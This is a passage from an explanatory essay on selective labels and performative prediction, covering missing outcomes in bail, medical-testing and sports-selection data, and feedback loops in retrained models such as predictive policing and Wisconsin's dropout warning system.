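A model trained only on cases with D = 1 estimates E[Y | X, D = 1], the average outcome of selected cases with features X. The academy wants E[Y | X], the average for everyone with those features. The first quantity exceeds the second by

P(D = 0 | X) × (E[Y | X, D = 1] − E[Y | X, D = 0]).

The model's error for cases that look the same in the data is the share of them that the selector rejected, multiplied by the difference in average outcome between those selected and those rejected. Suppose an academy took half of all boys who were 141 cm tall and ran a sprint in 5.1 seconds. If the boys it took average 6 out of 10 as adults and the others would have averaged 5, the model predicts 6 instead of the correct 5.5.

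Selective labels are therefore harmless if selected and rejected cases with the same features would have had the same average outcome. This is true when the selector chose at random or used only those features. The error is also small when the selector rejected hardly anyone. And the missing outcomes don't matter when people apply the model only to cases that passed the same selection, as when an academy uses its former players' records to make predictions about its current ones.

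Even if X contains everything the selector knew, each kind of case must also have had some chance of selection. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call this condition overlap. If the academy has never taken a boy shorter than 130 cm, its archive contains no outcomes for such boys, however large it is, and a model can only extrapolate from taller ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that we should expect such gaps, because experts consistently reject the cases they find easy to judge. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

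Medical researchers have long studied a version of this problem called *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a quick test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then order the definitive test for everyone flagged and for one in ten of the rest. Among patients with a definitive result, the quick test seems to catch 98% of the ill (80 of 82) and clear 47% of the healthy (81 of 171), while the true figures are 80% and 90%.

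An analyst can correct the figures by counting each selected patient ten times if the doctors picked the one in ten at random. The same correction gives the wrong answer if the doctors picked the patients who looked most unwell, and the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some decision-makers select more people than others. In a hypothetical example, two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 commit a crime or miss their court date. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 80 do.

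To test an algorithm, an analyst starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 200 the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released. If fewer than 80 of them offend or fail to appear, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge. The analyst knows what all 700 did because the lenient judge released them all.

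The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants, which random assignment ensures. It also can't test an algorithm that would release more than 900 defendants or any of the 100 whom the lenient judge jailed. The comparison credits the algorithm with those 100 decisions, including any that the judge based on something missing from the data, so it tests a lenient judge helped by an algorithm rather than the algorithm alone.

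*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures made the study a standard argument for algorithmic advice in court. But the model would release some people whom the judges had jailed, so the results depend partly on estimates of what those people would have done if released.

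### A trial of advice to judges

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later tested a risk score on real decisions in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns it into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in randomly selected cases.

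A trial like this can show whether advice reduces errors even though many outcomes are missing. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without. Without advice, the judge releases 750 defendants on a signature, of whom 150 offend and 600 don't. With advice, the judge releases 700, of whom 120 offend and 580 don't.

The advice has prevented 30 mistaken releases. Nobody can count the harmless defendants who had to post bail. But because the court assigned cases at random, the two groups contain about the same number of harmless defendants. If the judge released 20 fewer of them with advice, 20 more had to post bail. In that case, the advice has reduced the total number of errors by 10, although the total remains unknown in both groups.

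In the trial, the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge required bail in 25% of cases without the recommendation and 26% with it, and the judge's agreement with the recommendation rose from 70% to about 75%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the score alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge, although that model is now at least two years old.

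The score never determined a decision by itself in the trial, so its performance on its own is harder to measure. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the difficulty with an example from his work for a small-loans company. If loan officers approved an application that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records show who was right, but if they refused one that the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no evidence.

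In 195 of the 943 Dane County cases without advice, the score recommended bail but the judge released the defendant, so the outcomes are known. In another 89, the score recommended release but the judge required bail, so the outcomes under release are unknown. The score could have been right in all 89 or wrong in all of them, which leaves a range of 19 percentage points for the difference between its error rate and the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining evidence from cases with and without advice. D'Amour shows that this works better than comparing an algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker, as Lakkaraju and colleagues had done.

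The trial suggests that a court can't expect gains like those in the New York study just by giving its judges a risk score. It doesn't refute that study, which used a more sophisticated model and simulated letting it replace judges instead of advising them.

### Estimating what rejected cases would have done

Chen and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to train a model as well as to test one. They treat the choice of judge as an *instrument*, something that affects whether an outcome is on record but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Let Z stand for the judge and let Y be 1 if a defendant offends. Under certain assumptions, the share who would offend among all defendants with features X is

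Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With only two judges, this formula divides the difference in recorded offenders by the difference in releases. For the lenient and strict judges above, assuming that all their defendants look the same in the data, it gives (180 − 80) / (900 − 700), or 50%.

The lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them offended. If all 100 jailed defendants would also have offended, the total would be 280, so the true share must be between 18% and 28%, and the formula's estimate of 50% is too high. The 50% is the share of offenders among the 200 extra defendants whom only the lenient judge would release, assuming this judge also releases everyone the strict judge would. Those 200 are riskier than average because the strict judge had a reason to jail them. A model trained on everyone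 released would estimate 16%, which is too low.

The formula works only if any unrecorded information that predicts offending is unrelated to how much the choice of judge affects a defendant's chance of release. Skilled judges would usually violate this assumption, and Chen and colleagues consider it too strong. As an alternative, they calculate a range like 18% to 28% for each kind of defendant and train a model to make the fewest errors in the worst case within those ranges. This is safer, but the ranges are narrow only if at least one judge releases nearly everyone. The method also needs decision-makers who receive similar cases, which random assignment provides in some courts but rarely in sports academies.

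### Filling in the blanks

De-Arteaga and colleagues' method of learning from consistent experts might help with kinds of cases that no decision-maker has ever selected, where comparing decision-makers doesn't. In the 2018 version, they first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If a case's predicted chance of selection is below 5%, they fill in the missing outcome with the experts' implied prediction, such as "no danger to the child". They then train a second model on both the recorded and filled-in outcomes.

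They tried this on calls about 47,305 children to the hotline in Allegheny County. It made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few calls were of a kind that staff almost never investigated. It helped in an altered version of the data, in which staff confidently dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. On that data, a model trained only on recorded outcomes did much worse, but this showed only when the test included the dismissed calls.

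The records also contain only one worker's decision on each call, so a confident prediction might reflect the habits of a single person. The later version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' method checks for this by calculating how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. If most of the influence on a prediction comes from a few workers, the method doesn't treat the prediction as a sign that workers agree.

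Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, take a different approach for medical records that count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women for heart disease less often than equally ill men, a model trained on such records will underestimate women's risk. The method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses:

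1. Train a model to predict illness, using only tested patients.
2. Train another model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested.
3. Keep the real results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the illness model's current prediction as a provisional result.
4. Retrain the illness model on everyone, lowering its predictions for untested patients, especially those who had a high chance of a test.
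5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The adjustment in step 4 is meant to offset the extra illness recorded among the kinds of patients doctors test most. In one simulation, where doctors tested a quarter of the patients, the new method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. Training on tested patients alone did better, at 0.815, but was less reliable. Its AUC fell to 0.623 in the least favourable version of the simulation, while the new method's never fell below 0.768.

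Chang and Wiens also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had been tested, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct. They then hid some of the diagnoses according to a simulated testing rule. The method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses, but neither predicted sepsis well.

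The method assumes that doctors' decisions to test depend only on recorded information. If that is true, a model trained only on tested patients is already correct given enough data, and the method mainly helps when data are scarce. If it is false, the illness model's first predictions are wrong, and step 3 assigns those wrong predictions to the untested patients as provisional results. The method also can't learn anything about patients who had no chance of a test.

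### Heart tests and electrocardiograms

Doctors in the electrocardiogram (ECG) study by Schubert and colleagues did use information that the models lacked. The data came from the emergency department of a large academic hospital. In 2,437 visits, doctors ordered cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test, within ten days, and 796 of these patients had a stent or bypass operation. The models learned to predict those operations from the ECG. In another 65,854 visits, doctors ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and 8,362 of those patients had a serious cardiac event within 30 days.

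Some conditions that lead to an operation are clearly visible on an ECG, but others may not be. *Unstable angina*, in which the heart gets too little blood but blood tests detect no damage, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors who suspect it often rely on the patient's symptoms.

A made-up example with 1,000 patients who have a normal ECG and 1,000 who have an abnormal one shows how this can reverse a model's predictions. In each group, 100 patients have an illness that the ECG can't show, and doctors test 90 of them because of their symptoms. Another 300 patients in the abnormal group have an illness that the ECG does show. Among patients without the hidden illness, doctors test 5% of those with a normal ECG and 90% of those with an abnormal one.

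| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill, among all patients | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 40% (400 of 1,000) |
| Ill, among tested patients | 67% (90 of 135) | 40% (360 of 900) |
| Ill, among untested patients | 1% (10 of 865) | 40% (40 of 100) |

A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that, within that group, those with a normal ECG are more likely to be ill. When the model is applied to untested patients, the same rule ranks the people at lowest risk as the most likely to be ill.

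The usual correction gives more weight to tested patients whose recorded features made a test unlikely. It fails here because all 135 tested patients with a normal ECG get the same weight, so the illness rate among them stays at 67%. Schubert and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. The AUC among untested patients was 0.378 both without weights and with weights based on the model's inputs. It rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the clinical signs that had guided the doctors' choice of whom to test, but real records often lack that information. Training only on illness that the ECG can show also gave 0.638. With strongly selective testing, the predictions became worse than chance once hidden illness made up about 35% to 40% of all cases.

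They then tested whether the choice of target matters in real patients. They trained separate models for different diagnoses and applied them to the patients from the first hospital. The training ECGs came from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had the invasive test.

| Diagnosis the model learned to predict | AUC for that diagnosis, Chongqing | AUC for operations, tested patients at the first hospital | AUC for cardiac events, untested patients at the first hospital |
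| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a typical ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Other heart attacks (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any of the last three | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 |

A developer who could evaluate these models only on tested patients at the first hospital would choose the one for the broad diagnosis, which had the highest AUC in that group (0.687). That model was almost useless for untested patients. The model for blocked arteries had a lower AUC among tested patients but performed best among untested ones.

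The unstable angina result, which looks the most dramatic, also has a simpler explanation than selective testing. The Chongqing counts imply that each patient had at most one of the three diagnoses, so patients with heart attacks were labeled as not having unstable angina. A model trained on those labels would learn to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, even if doctors had tested everyone. This doesn't explain why the three models trained on operations failed, so their failure is better evidence that selective testing caused the reversal.

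Those models also did worse than chance at predicting deaths, with AUCs from 0.387 to 0.442. Deaths are a useful check because hospitals record them whether or not a doctor orders a heart test, although many deaths will have had other causes. Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing a diagnosis that the model's inputs can reveal, or adding information such as symptoms and blood tests. They also recommend evaluating the model on untested patients wherever possible.

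### How hockey players age

Professional sport also selects people repeatedly. *Estimation of Player Aging Curves Using Regression and Imputation* (Schuckers, Lopez and Macdonald, 2021) studied how scoring changes with age among 2,276 NHL forwards. About 63% of them played in the league at 23 or 24, but only about 9% at 18 or at 36. If an analyst simply fits a curve to all the recorded seasons, forwards seem to start improving again at about 33.

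This is because only very good players still have a place at that age. Suppose a star scores 1.0 points per game at 32 and 0.9 at 36, while an ordinary player scores 0.5 at 32 and has left the league by 36. The average recorded score rises from 0.75 to 0.9, even though the star has got worse and the ordinary player probably has too.

Analysts often deal with this by comparing players only with themselves. The *delta method* takes everyone who played in two consecutive seasons, averages the change in their scoring, and joins the yearly averages into a curve. For NHL forwards, the curve peaks at about 26 and then falls, which is much more believable. But a player whose scoring collapses may lose his place before the next season, and then his decline never enters the average. Schuckers and colleagues cite a baseball analysis confirming that when poor performance drives players out, ageing looks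 milder among those who remain.

They compared ten methods on simulated careers, where they knew the true curve. The two best methods each combined a flexible age curve with a separate baseline for each player. One used only the recorded seasons, while the other also filled in the missing ones with values drawn from the model's own predictions. Their curves were almost identical, which makes sense because a model's predictions contain no new information about the missing seasons.

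Giving each player his own baseline separates how good he is from how old he is. This works reasonably well because every forward in the data played at least one NHL season. An academy can't do the same for the boys it rejected, because it has no later results for them.

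## Retraining on data that the model has changed

The remedies for missing outcomes assume that the archive is finished. But once an academy uses a model to choose players, that model helps produce the records used to train the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical account of this loop, including the conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. A stable model can still be badly distorted, and new data won't reveal the distortion.

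### The data a model produces

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys model θ. (This D is unrelated to the selection decision D.) Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. That assumption fails for the lender whose high interest rates cause some of the defaults its model predicted.

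The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with cases Z from D(θ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about a case. Minimising this directly is hard, because it requires knowing how the data would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Institutions usually just retrain. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit the next model as though the distribution were fixed, and repeat. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, whereas an *optimal point* is a model with the lowest performative risk of all.

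Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas apply equally well to two groups of children. Suppose 60% of older children and 40% of younger ones would reach a good standard if nobody made predictions. Groups with higher predictions get better coaching, so a group's actual success rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point its prediction is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

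| Model | Predicted, older | Actual, older | Predicted, younger | Actual, younger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 60% | 62.5% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Stable point | 63.3% | 63.3% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Optimal point | 70% | 65% | 30% | 35% |

The optimal model's predictions are five points off, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.230 against 0.232) because exaggerated predictions push the groups further apart, which makes each child's result easier to guess. The model is "optimal" only in the sense that it makes results easiest to predict. An academy that minimised performative risk would treat the younger children worse than one that kept retraining.

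### How feedback amplifies a gap

The same arithmetic fits in one line. Let g be the gap that a model predicts between two groups, δ the gap that some outside cause would produce by itself, and ε the share of the predicted gap that the predictions add to the next data. Then

next gap = δ + εg.

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, a model that starts by predicting no gap will predict a gap of 0.2 after one retraining, then 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375 after the next three. The predicted gap approaches δ/(1 − ε) = 0.4, which is twice the gap there would be without feedback.

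If the cause disappears, perhaps because the children have grown up and a few months of age no longer matter, δ becomes zero and the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. This kind of feedback amplifies a distortion while its cause lasts but doesn't entrench it.

| Feedback (ε) | Gap when δ = 0.2 | A gap of 0.4 after the cause has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | Settles at 0.13 | Halves each round and changes direction |
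| 0.5 | Settles at 0.4 | Halves each round |
| 0.9 | Settles at 2.0 | Shrinks by a tenth each round |
| 1 | Grows by 0.2 each round | Stays at 0.4 |
| 1.1 | Grows faster and faster | Grows by a tenth each round |

The distinction is less reassuring when ε is just below 1. If ε is 0.9, the gap takes about 22 retrainings to shrink to a tenth of its size, or about 22 years for an academy that retrains once a year.

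The negative value in the table describes self-defeating predictions, which make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. But a prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. If a federation gave extra coaching to the children with the lowest predictions, its model would be more like the readmission model, and the feedback would shrink the gap.

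*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a limit of the same form for datasets that mix human labels with a model's own. If people label m new records each round, the model labels k, and each training run adds at most δ of bias, then the total added bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. If ε is the model's share of new labels, k/(m + k), this limit equals δ/(1 − ε). With equal numbers of human and model labels, the total added bias is at most 2δ, however many times the developer retrains.

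### When retraining settles

The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues needs three constants:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the records to turn one distribution into the other. Changing the parameters by one unit may move the data by at most ε.
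- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a case or the model changes. If β is small, slightly different data pull the parameters in only a slightly different direction.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If γ is large, the data pin down the best model firmly.

By the theorem, retraining any two models, each on the data it produces, leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining therefore converges to a single stable point from any starting model. For squared error in the gap example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. A related result bounds the distance between the stable and optimal points, and the bound shrinks as ε does.

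Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. No stable point exists, so retraining can alternate forever. A model that predicts 1 produces zeros, so the next model predicts 0, which produces ones.

Jumps like this are common because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cut-off. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They propose picking a model at random from a suitable mixture instead of always using the same one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that standard online learning methods that satisfy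 a usual performance guarantee produce a stable mixture however the data respond. The method in the minimal deployments paper finds such a mixture after trying far fewer models.

In the jumping example, a stable mixture switches at random between predictions just below and just above one half. Half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and no fixed prediction would have fitted them better. Yet every prediction is wrong by about one half, so stability guarantees very little about how useful a model is.

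### Why a stable model looks accurate

An auditor who checks the model that predicts a gap of 0.4 against new records finds a gap of 0.4. Retraining gives 0.4 again, and so does next year's data. The model's deployment helped to produce the data used in all these checks, so they cannot show that the gap would be 0.2 if people stopped acting on the predictions. Farina and Perdomo write that such a model shapes the data so that its predictions "look optimal in hindsight".

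Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that data from a single deployment can confirm that a model is stable. Confirming that it is optimal would require comparing it with every alternative, each judged on the data it would produce. A larger test set doesn't help, because it doesn't show what would happen under a different model.

The reassuring results also hold only while outside conditions stay the same. *Performative Prediction* assumes that the data depend only on the deployed model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lets outside causes change the data too, so the stable point can drift. An auditor who sees a once-accurate model begin to fail therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether the model or something else changed the data.

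### When a gap outlives its cause

In the gap recursion, the influence of the past fades quickly because the next data depend only on the latest model and on causes that are still active. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the standard theory assumes that the environment responds to each model as if it were the first. The table shows one exception, which occurs when feedback is at least 1. Thresholds and history can also entrench a distortion even when feedback appears to be below 1.

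The academy's fixed bar is a threshold of this kind, since it preserved the surplus of older children after their age advantage had gone. A labelling model can do something similar. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers that give no clue whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always picks the most likely label will label all of them nurses.

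To extend their example, suppose people label half of each new dataset, the model labels the other half, and the true share of nurses later falls to 40%. The next dataset is still 70% "nurse" (half of 40% plus half of 100%), so the model permanently labels everyone a nurse. If a model assigned labels at random in their training proportions, the share it labeled "nurse" would approach 40% within a few rounds.

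History can have an even stronger effect. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer and two districts with an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

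Even if both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random rather than even, and its distribution depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 30 red and 10 black, district A will probably end up with around 75% of the patrols. Nothing corrects the original imbalance, even though no cause remains to sustain it, so this is entrenchment in the full sense.

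The mistake is using counts of crimes without accounting for how often each district was patrolled. Dividing each district's recorded crimes by its number of patrols would show that the officer finds crimes at the same rate per patrol in both. A scouting department would make the same mistake if it sent its scouts wherever it had found players before and judged each region by the number of players found.

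When the crime rates differ, the long-run result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10% in one district and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. But if each district starts with 1,000 records, under their model the second would reach nine patrols in ten only after tens of trillions of recorded crimes. Over any realistic period, the starting counts affect patrols far more than a one-point difference in crime.

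The shift is much faster if the system discards old records, because each new one then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, in which each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of being removed every round. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Based on estimated rates of drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it received nearly all of them when the simulation counted only crimes that patrols had found.

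Including crimes that residents report helps correct the patrol split, since those reports don't depend on where the officer went. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula for the urn without forgetting gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, which is slightly too many. This assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting for this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how heavily each district is patrolled. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes that officers find there. In the simulations, the patrols then settled close to the correct shares.

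### Which signals retraining favours

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more optimistic result than the entrenchment in the urn. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for each case is the sum of a *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model, and ε times the model's prediction. This is the gap recursion applied to every case at once, with the stable signal in place of δ.

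If ε lies between 0 and 1, retraining converges to the stable signal multiplied by 1/(1 − ε), so the predictions are too extreme but rank the cases correctly. At ε = 1, no stable point exists. Above 1, the formula gives a point that has the two groups the wrong way round, and ordinary retraining moves away from it. For example, with δ = 0.2 and ε = 1.5, retraining would reproduce a predicted gap of exactly −0.4, since 0.2 + 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.4.

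Hardt's main result is that even very strong positive feedback need not obscure the stable signal. One way to prevent this is to penalise large predictions during training. A penalty of strength λ divides each update by 1 + λ, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1 + λ. Another is to rescale the model to a fixed size after each round, which leaves its ranking of cases unchanged. Hardt proves that the rescaled model's ranking approaches that of the stable signal from almost any starting point.

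Suppose clicks on a website depend 90% on where the model displayed an item and 10% on the item's quality. The rescaled model still ends up ranking by quality, but by Hardt's measure it may need about 22 retrainings to reduce its error to a tenth of its initial value.

Under the same conditions, the starting model's influence dies out, so a biased first archive shouldn't have a permanent effect. How quickly it dies out depends on whether the developer keeps old data. Suppose half of each round's new data comes from the real world and half from the latest model. Training only on the new data cuts the original error to less than a tenth of its size in four rounds. The same reduction takes about 125 rounds if the developer keeps and trains on all the data, and the first archive was as large as one round of new data.

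The stable signal need not measure merit. Hardt's example is the quality of an item, but the proof requires only that the signal doesn't depend on the model. If an academy trains a model to predict performance at age ten, the January boy's extra height helps him whatever the model predicted, so it is part of the stable signal and retraining will preserve it. Retraining will also preserve a preference shared by coaches who never look at the model. It can remove a distortion that only the first archive contained, but not one that people keep adding to the new data.

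The correct ranking also depends on feedback being equally strong for everyone. Hardt shows that if it varies, the stable prediction for each case is its signal divided by 1 minus its feedback strength, ε. Suppose the December boy has a signal of 6 and feedback of 0.2, while the January boy has a signal of 5 and feedback of 0.5, because coaches respond more eagerly to good predictions about big boys. The model settles at 7.5 for the December boy and 10 for the January boy, which reverses their order. Uneven feedback seems likely wherever a place in a programme changes what people become, and penalising large predictions doesn't reliably restore the correct order.

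### Measuring the feedback

An analyst who knew ε could calculate how much of a stable gap came from its original cause. With a gap of 0.4 and ε of 0.5, the cause accounts for 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.2. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to find ε if the feedback stays constant. In the earlier sequence, the predicted gap went from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.3. The second change was half the first, so ε is 0.5.

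This works with unlimited data. As retraining converges, successive models differ less and less, and in real samples random error soon exceeds those differences. If outside causes also change the data, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical method. An institution deploys slightly altered versions of its model, observes how the data change, and estimates how much a small change in the current model would change the next one. This quantity is the local equivalent of ε. If the institution already knows exactly how the model affects the data, as when it sets the rule that assigns help, it can skip the altered versions.

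The method also gives margins of error for the model at each round and for the stable point. Ordinary formulas make these margins too narrow because they ignore errors from earlier rounds. An unrepresentative sample produces a slightly wrong model, which produces slightly wrong data for training the next model. When the model has one parameter, the variance of the next estimate is the variance from the new sample plus ε² times the variance of the previous estimate.

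Gao and colleagues tested this in four settings, simulating each 10,000 times. The table shows the percentage of intervals (or regions, when there were several parameters) that contained the true stable point, against a target of 95%.

| Setting | Feedback strength | Trained once | Retrained, ordinary margins | Retrained, corrected margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending, mild feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
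| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Extra support for pupils | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Choosing a language model's response mode | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Even when feedback is mild, the result of a single round of training is clearly a poor predictor of where retraining will end. Correcting for inherited errors matters much less unless feedback is strong. The lending data were artificial, the pupils' responses came from a simulator fitted to real data, and the language-model test used real questions with a simplified retraining rule. The margins for the stable point also hold only if feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge and the data change smoothly with the model, so they would not apply to an academy with a fixed bar.

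## Feedback measured in deployed systems and language models

In a feedback loop, people act on a prediction and change the outcome, and the changed outcome then enters the data for the next model. To measure feedback in a real institution, researchers have to trace a change in the predictions through both steps. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) attempted this for house prices in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* and noted that researchers had rarely traced a whole loop. The field studies from schools and hospitals cover only the first step, so they can show whether people's responses confirm or cancel a prediction, but not what the next model learns.

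The rest of the evidence comes from simulations, where researchers set how outcomes respond to a model's decisions, and from laboratory retraining, where a real model shapes its own training data but isn't used to make decisions about people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system that starts out unbiased and whose decisions raise or lower the chance of a positive outcome by 20%. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, the prediction errors for two groups of users settled at about 0.2 and −0.2. This shows that feedback alone can make an unbiased model biased, but it doesn't measure how strong feedback is in real systems, because the researchers chose its strength.

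*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses real records from the German employment agency to illustrate a theory about pilot projects. Suppose a job centre in Bavaria gives training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and they find work sooner as a result. The agency then wants to know how well the model will predict in the rest of Germany. In the worst case, the people in the pilot behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the pilot makes the model look better than it is. The guarantee on the model's error also weakens as the agency assigns more people to training. These results are theoretical limits on what could happen and do not measure what a deployed model did.

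### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labels pupils who score below about 0.755 high-risk and those who score between about 0.755 and 0.815 moderate-risk. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared pupils just on either side of each cut-off between risk labels. These pupils are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off can be attributed to the label. They estimated that labelling pupils high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that labelling them moderate-risk instead of low-risk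 raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

Both estimates suggest that the warnings prevented some of the dropouts they predicted, but both are also consistent with no effect. The estimates apply only to pupils near the cut-offs in districts that used the system at least once a year. The result may be weak because schools lacked the guidance or money to help the pupils they were warned about. Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 American schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

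Stronger support for students can have a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

The Wisconsin system learns from pupils it has already labelled. Each year, the state trains a new model on the five most recent cohorts with known results. It trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on the eighth-graders of 2011–12 to 2015–16, and the system had scored at least the last three of these cohorts. Perdomo and colleagues did not measure how this changed the later models, but a hypothetical group of pupils shows what could happen. If 74% would graduate without help, an accurate model labels them high-risk. Help raises the rate to 79%, so a model retrained on their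 results labels them moderate-risk. If schools then withdraw the help, the rate falls back to 74% and the high-risk label returns. The five-year training window would make these swings slower and less distinct.

A successful warning system should therefore appear to exaggerate the risk. The Wisconsin scores do exaggerate it, but by too much for the help to be the main reason. White pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80% had scores of about 0.35, which is 45 points lower, while the estimated effect of the help was only about 5 points. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores of about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach these White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

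### Warnings that prompt effective treatment

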